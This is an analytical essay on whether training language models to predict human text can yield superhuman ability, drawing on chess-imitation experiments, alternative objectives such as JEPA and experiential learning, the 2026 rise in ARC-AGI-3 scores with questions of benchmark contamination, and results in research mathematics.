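An objective can reward an ability that no finite model acquires, and a model can have an ability that its ordinary output never shows. It helps to start with the ideal case. If P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the model's, then

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the irreducible loss. The second term is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they are identical. A perfect predictor therefore reproduces the distribution of its training text.

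Some AI researchers conclude that scaling pretraining can't lead to superintelligence, because nothing on the web was written by a superintelligence. Suppose someone prompts a base model with "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is". On today's web, that sentence mostly continues with "still unknown" or with an advertisement for a supplement. Even if the model had worked out a cure, it would correctly predict that the text was very unlikely to continue with it. Presenting the prompt as a page from a medical textbook of 2050 wouldn't help much, since most such pages on today's web are fiction. Fine-tuning on questions and answers trains the model to imitate a different author, who doesn't know the cure either.

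On this view, learning to predict text and learning what is true coincide only early in training. At that stage, every fact a model learns, such as that Paris is in France, improves its predictions. Later, more of the possible improvement comes from predicting which mistakes people will make.

Text may also not contain enough information to identify what produced it. Many theories of how the mind works could fit everything people have written, and even an ideal reader couldn't be sure which one is right. Scientists rule out theories by doing experiments, which a model can't do while it trains on a fixed body of text.

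Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting all the text on the internet can take more intelligence than even the smartest person who wrote any of it has, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer of this line only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. If it guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes, its loss on the first factor is ln 21, or about 3.0, treating each number as one token. If it can factor the product and knows that the smaller prime comes first, its loss is zero. For primes with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer, but the objective would still reward a model that found one.

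*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also gives everyday examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. Researchers write a paper's results section after running their experiment, but a predictor has to anticipate what they found. An author may spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict with a fixed number of steps per word. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make also takes more ability than making it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being equally error-prone herself.

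This exposes a gap in the argument about Alzheimer's disease. Predicting text written entirely by humans can still require superhuman inference, because facts about the world determine some of the words. A user could give the model the methods section of a trial that nobody has run and read the predicted results. The model would predict what journals publish, including their bias toward positive findings, but accurate forecasts of published trials would still be extremely valuable. So the model's predictions should be close to the truth where the facts determine what people write, but less so where people write what they believe or what sells.

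Yudkowsky goes further and calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Several commenters objected, one of them replying that being a human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people do better at it. Another noted that difficulty depends on the standard, because predicting text well enough to function like a typical person is much easier than predicting it almost perfectly. But even a commenter who called the reasoning invalid didn't dispute that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. This property of the objective is enough to defeat the argument that models must stop at human ability because humans wrote their training text.

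In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguishes the model from the characters it produces. A passage quoted in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defines a simulator as any model that learns by self-supervised prediction, whether of language, code or game states. Repeatedly sampling from the model's predictions can generate sequences that follow the regularities it has learned. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* contrasts this with earlier ideas of AI, such as an agent with a built-in goal. According to janus, what a model can learn is limited by what all the texts together imply about the structure of the world, rather than by the ability of their best author. A mediocre answer may therefore mean only that the prompt called for a mediocre character. Lunt similarly observes that a language model may play its best chess only if the user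 tells it to pretend to be Magnus Carlsen, but he considers this a defect.

### What a finite model learns

Real models fall well short of optimal text prediction, so it matters a lot how they lower their loss. According to Yudkowsky, Ilya Sutskever holds that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes that produced it. In his essay for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki likewise describes pretraining as building a compressor, and he thinks nearly all of a model's intelligence comes from it.

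Addition shows why compression might force understanding. There are 100 million sums of two numbers below 10,000. Storing every answer at 15 bits each would take 188 megabytes, while a program that adds needs only a few lines. A model with few parameters to spare needs fewer of them to reduce its loss if it learns to add, and can then use the rest for something else. Limited capacity therefore pushes the model towards a general rule in this case, whereas Lunt sees it as a reason to expect waste.

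The compression argument applies only to patterns that have a short explanation. A telephone number has none, so a model can memorise it but not understand it. Prediction can also be perfect without understanding, as Liu and colleagues showed by building a lookup table for an artificial language. Such a table would be impossibly large for ordinary text, which is the main reason to expect real models to learn a better method.

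A finite model might even improve on its training text in ways a perfect predictor wouldn't. Children who have learned how English forms the past tense often say "goed" before they learn the exception. A model might similarly apply a sound rule where people usually make mistakes, then lose this advantage as it fits the text more exactly. Nobody has shown that this happens on any useful scale.

Pachocki thinks that AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it has recently done in mathematics. If that happened, systems built on text prediction would clearly have produced knowledge that their training text lacked. Critics could still credit reinforcement learning and reasoning instead of text prediction. Sutskever is less optimistic about scale, but this is consistent with his view of prediction, because an objective can reward understanding without limit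 even if further progress becomes too expensive.

### Can an imitator outplay its teachers?

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess models trained only on the written moves and results of games between human players. One model learned from players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. Each played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. The first two reached ratings of around 1,500, well above everyone they had learned from. The third didn't surpass the players it had learned from.

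The first two surpassed theirs only when the researchers changed how the models chose their moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that exact imitation can't do it if each of k experts is equally likely to answer any given question. A perfect predictor then behaves like their average, so its expected reward R is

R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k

and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. To get better moves, the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks its less likely options. In the usual method, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

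The table applies this to two invented positions in which human players find the good move 40% of the time. In the first, their other choices are spread evenly over six bad moves. In the second, their other choices are all the same bad move.

| Temperature | Chance of the good move, six different mistakes | Chance of the good move, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
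| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature acts as a majority vote. It removes mistakes that vary from player to player, but makes the model certain to repeat a common one. In the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably those where a single blunder would decide the game.

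Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because the players it learned from chose moves that were too similar. In positions common enough to measure, players' moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player may resemble a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random errors. They stress that they have shown only that a model can remove errors, and have no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

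Their proof about exact imitation also assumes that all experts are equally likely to answer any given question, which isn't true on the web. Physicists write much of the text about physics, and lawyers write much of the text about law. A model that imitated both groups perfectly would know more than any one physicist or lawyer, even at a temperature of 1. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a model to surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Its experiments with simulated experts suggest that diverse training data helps. Denoising and selection still depend on somebody in the data getting the answer right. A superintelligence would need generalization, and the chess ratings provide the least evidence about that.

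### Predicting an engine instead of people

Ruoss and colleagues kept prediction as the objective but changed what the model had to predict. They took positions from 10 million human chess games on Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one computer almost 8,900 days. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 ranges and trained transformers to predict which range each estimate fell into, using a form of cross-entropy loss. To play, the model evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

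The largest model reached a rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2,299 against other programs. It didn't search ahead. It also couldn't rely on memory, because nearly every new game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. Even the version with 9 million parameters played far better than the models of Zhang and colleagues, which were more than five times larger. The ratings are only roughly comparable, because the two groups used different opponents. Both groups drew their positions from human games on the same website, so the imitators seem to have played weakly because they were trained to predict human moves, not because prediction itself is a poor objective.

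The model remained weaker than Stockfish, the chess engine that generated its training data. Given the same thinking time as when it generated that data, Stockfish finished the tournament 412 Elo points ahead, so the model could expect to score about 9% of the points in a match between them. Ruoss and colleagues think a better architecture or training method may do more to close the gap than a larger model.

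More importantly, the superhuman target came from Stockfish, an engine that already existed. No comparable system exists for legal strategy or drug discovery. Lunt makes the general point that preparing high-quality data takes, in the limit, the intelligence that the developer is trying to create.

Games do let a program improve without a stronger player to learn from. AlphaGo Zero could do this because the rules of Go determine who has won. It compared its moves with those found by a search that its own network guided. The search found better moves than the network alone, the network learned to predict them, and the improved network then guided a better search. Lunt's account obscures this by describing the program as comparing its moves with the real best move, as if that move were already known.

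### Alternatives to text prediction

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to predict something more abstract than words or pixels. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, condenses each observation into a list of numbers. Another takes the condensed version of x and predicts the condensed version of y, for example the next few seconds of a video. In its simplest form, training minimises

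‖predictor(encoder(x)) − encoder(y)‖²

The encoder can discard details such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, which a model that predicts pixels would have to account for. This comes close to the selective learning that Lunt asks for. The method needs a safeguard, though, because an encoder that produced the same numbers for every observation would reduce the error to zero and learn nothing. The encoder also discards what is hard to predict, which may be what someone cares about, such as the winning numbers in a lottery.

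LeCun thinks language models lack a good world model, a representation of how the world works that an agent can use to simulate actions before taking them. Meta used a version of JEPA to control a robot that moved objects on command, including objects it hadn't encountered before. Transformer reports that simulating actions this way still works only for fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend the approach to abstract problems, such as breaking down a business goal into steps.

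His supporters also point to how little experience people need. In Florida, a learner driver must complete 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. (The learner also has years of experience of moving around and watching traffic, so the comparison flatters humans somewhat.)

In a 2025 essay on what they call the "era of experience", David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton propose agents that learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the results, with rewards that come from the environment. In their view, human data can't contain discoveries that no human has made, and a model trained on it never learns the results of its own actions. For example, it can learn to predict a doctor's advice without learning whether the patient recovered.

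Sutton and Andrew Barto developed one of the basic methods for such agents, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. After each step, the agent corrects its estimate V of how much reward will follow from its current situation s:

V(s) ← V(s) + a × (r + g × V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, a is the size of the correction, and g, a number up to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Like a language model, the agent learns by correcting its predictions, but it predicts reward, and its own actions produce the data it learns from.

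Such an agent isn't confined to what people have written. But it needs a reward that reflects what people want, which is easy to define in chess and hard in most jobs. It also has to wait for results. A program can play millions of games of Go in a few days, but faster computers can't shorten a five-year drug trial. Starting from human text avoids much of that waiting, which is a strong practical reason to pretrain a model before it learns from its own experience.

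## Do models improve on problems unlike their training data?

In *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, Lunt also predicts that newer self-supervised models will keep improving on ordinary benchmarks but will "barely improve" on new games at least as complex as chess. He allows that a language model might learn chess from the huge record of chess games.

The prediction follows from Lunt's view of how models think. A language model can learn a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Lunt thinks this learning is shallow because "models think with their weights" (most of their parameters), and few of the patterns they have learned apply to a new game.

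The nearest existing test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026.

### Games without instructions

In the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules the player had to discover earlier. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so players have to rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and block one another. They also compared the games with each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions.

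Ten members of the public tried each game, and a typical attempt took about seven minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. That is what it means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games, so a typical person might not be able to finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people who finish a level take a median of h actions and the model takes a, the model scores

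S = (h/a)²

for that level, and zero if it doesn't finish. A game with n levels then scores

(1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ)/(1 + 2 + … + n)

There is a small bonus for beating the human figure, but it can't raise a game's score above the weighted share of levels completed. Only moves count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. For a game with five levels, the formula gives:

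| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes all five levels in as many actions as people | 100% |
| Finishes all five in twice as many | 25% |
| Finishes all five in four times as many | 6% |
| Finishes only the first three, in as many as people | 40% |
| Finishes only the first, in four times as many | 0.4% |

Because of the square, a model that halves its number of actions quadruples its score. Part of any steep rise in scores may therefore come from taking fewer actions rather than solving more levels.

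### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the highest of four leading models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives its score as 0.25% because the foundation initially used the second-best of the ten players as its human baseline.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 attempts by the next two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes some of the failures. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned a container by its fourth move and the key that poured paint by its sixth, but it never inferred that it had to aim the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Pong or Breakout and wasted moves following the wrong rules. Lunt could fairly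 have cited these mistakes as support, since patterns from the training data were interfering with the models' play.

The scores then rose very quickly. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with later standard-harness scores from *ARC Prize 2026*, an article by Faisal (2026) for the news site Paktechstan.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's own context management |
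|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize doesn't state the harness for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the neighbouring scores suggest the one in the last column.)

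The two columns differ in what the model can remember. Under the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps its hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the standard figure as the one the benchmark supports. That figure is also fairer for comparing developers. For Lunt's prediction, the last column seems at least as relevant. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, and people also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, takes a similar view in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings open to every customer but rejects software built for the benchmark.

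With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the human participants were paid about $13 per game they attempted.

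In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were and which changes to make, in order. When it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a guarded maze, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

### Did the developers train for this test?

A score on these games is informative only if the games are new to the model. The 110 private games have stayed private, but developers can study the 25 public ones and generate millions of others in the same style. The foundation believes something similar happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, in which the player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 once used the tests' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

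The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same suspicion about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It also only matched Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Sceptics of language models would predict this pattern of success on familiar material and failure when that material is rearranged.

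Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were broad, though much smaller. He expects progress on interactive puzzles to resemble progress on programming tests, where developers first trained for the most prominent benchmark and models then gradually learned to handle a wider range of problems.

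Two other results suggest that a high score can reflect preparation for the test. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. It competed on a different private set, so its score isn't exactly comparable with Astra's 62.7%, but a system built for these games evidently doesn't need a frontier developer's computers. Some models also do very well on the older puzzles but fail at the games. For example, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier tests and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

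The early scores may also have understated what models could do. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. The text versions weren't exact copies, since some of the puzzles are spatial. The foundation denies that reading the grid was the obstacle. In its own tests, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game when researchers gave it a harness with strategies built in, with the same grids as input. But it stayed at 0% on another game with the same harness, so the result shows only that the model could read the grids of one game.

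Training for the format probably explains part of the rise. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the private games use many mechanics that the public ones lack, and three companies' models scored close to the maximum.

### What the rise says about the prediction

Lunt's broader claim was that these systems would keep failing on novel problems, but they stopped failing on the ones in ARC-AGI-3 within a year. His argument about weights also looks too strong, because the models beat the human baseline without changing their parameters during play. They learned about each game entirely from their context and notes.

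However, the prediction was about games at least as complex as chess. The foundation designed its games for people to finish in about 20 minutes, with fixed rules and no skilled opponent. They are hard because players have to work out the rules. Most people can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but playing well is hard because so many positions can arise. A model could be excellent at discovering rules and still play a new game as complex as chess badly.

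The prediction was also about self-supervised models, and nobody has published a score for a pretrained model without further training. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists "base LLMs" for the two older tests, but these are general models that answer without extended reasoning, and they may have had plenty of post-training. Even these models still did poorly on the easiest ARC test in March 2026, according to ARC Prize. By contrast, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained on the test's public tasks, scored 75.7%. This supports Lunt on the narrow point that years of larger pretraining runs did little for such puzzles until developers added reasoning.

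Long hidden reasoning isn't always necessary, though. Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning effort set to "none", using OpenAI's context management. It could still reason by writing notes as it played, and its training had included a lot of reinforcement learning.

Lunt can therefore keep only part of his prediction by crediting reinforcement learning. He wrote that no amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback could fix a model that had already learned the wrong abstractions, but he also proposed new games as a training method. If developers improved their models by rewarding them for solving thousands of invented games, they did something close to what he recommended, except that they started from a text predictor.

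A decisive experiment would vary only the models' loss. A developer could take five base models from one family, each with a known loss, and use the same small set of examples to teach them the notation for game moves. Researchers would then invent several two-player games after the models' training cutoff and keep them secret. They could confirm that each game is deep enough by checking that a search program keeps getting stronger through as many doublings of its search time as it does in chess. Each model would play the same number of practice games and then use its notes from them when playing against search programs of graded strength.

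The practice matters because Lunt thinks that even a superintelligence couldn't play chess well from the rules alone. He predicts that ratings will stay nearly flat as loss falls. If they rose steadily, he would be wrong even on the strictest reading. The researchers should then give all five models the same reinforcement learning on other tasks and repeat the experiment. If ratings were flat before that training and rose with falling loss after it, prediction would not be enough by itself, but it would still be the source of an ability that other training brings out.

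### Research mathematics

Mathematics tests almost the opposite combination. Its rules are familiar and the training text contains many worked examples, but a research problem can require a very long chain of steps that nobody has written down.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level problems. According to The Next Web, citing Fortune, five figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. One was the FrontierMath score of a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, which fell from 87.8% to 78%. This is a reason to rely on outside measurements when comparing companies, but it matters little for Lunt's question, since either score would be very high for problems this hard.

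Open problems are a stronger test of novelty because no solution exists for a model to have memorised. OpenAI's results on these problems began at a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, one can choose loops so that every link belongs to exactly two of them. The claim is OpenAI's own, and the reliability of such a proof depends on how well mathematicians or a proof verifier have checked it.

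That same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, asks how a system that works on research problems can lose at games that he and his readers could beat fairly easily. OpenAI blames the standard harness for discarding the model's reasoning after every move, and reports 38.3% with two settings changed. That is nearly a fivefold increase over 7.8%, but OpenAI reports a tripling in its title, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. Even 38.3% is far below what one would expect from the model's performance in mathematics. Skill at long arguments in a familiar field and skill at discovering unfamiliar rules can evidently develop at different times. Lunt's prediction requires both skills at once, so neither the game scores nor the mathematics results settle it.

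Solved problems are also weak evidence of a success rate unless someone reports the failures. If one model tries 1,000 open problems and solves 20, and its successor tries 5,000 and solves 40, the number of solved problems doubles while the success rate falls from 2% to 0.8%. It is better to fix the list of problems and the budget for each before the run, publish every outcome, and use the same list and budget for the next model.

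Neither kind of success may carry over to other work. The foundation says current reasoning models can automate a field under two conditions: the base model must know enough about the field, and there must be an exact way to check answers. Mathematics meets both. Domain knowledge also limits human reasoning, so the foundation overstates the contrast between humans and models when it says otherwise. A brilliant mathematician with no legal training would reason badly about a tax dispute. But the mathematician could learn enough tax law to improve without an exact check on every attempt, and there is much less evidence that models can do the same.

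The games also satisfy the second condition, because each one shows the player when a level is complete. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games' closed goals and fixed mechanics don't represent the real world, and it declines to call Astra a general intelligence based on its results on them. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, on problems that require genuinely new ideas. The designers will need a way to judge the quality of those ideas to score the test.
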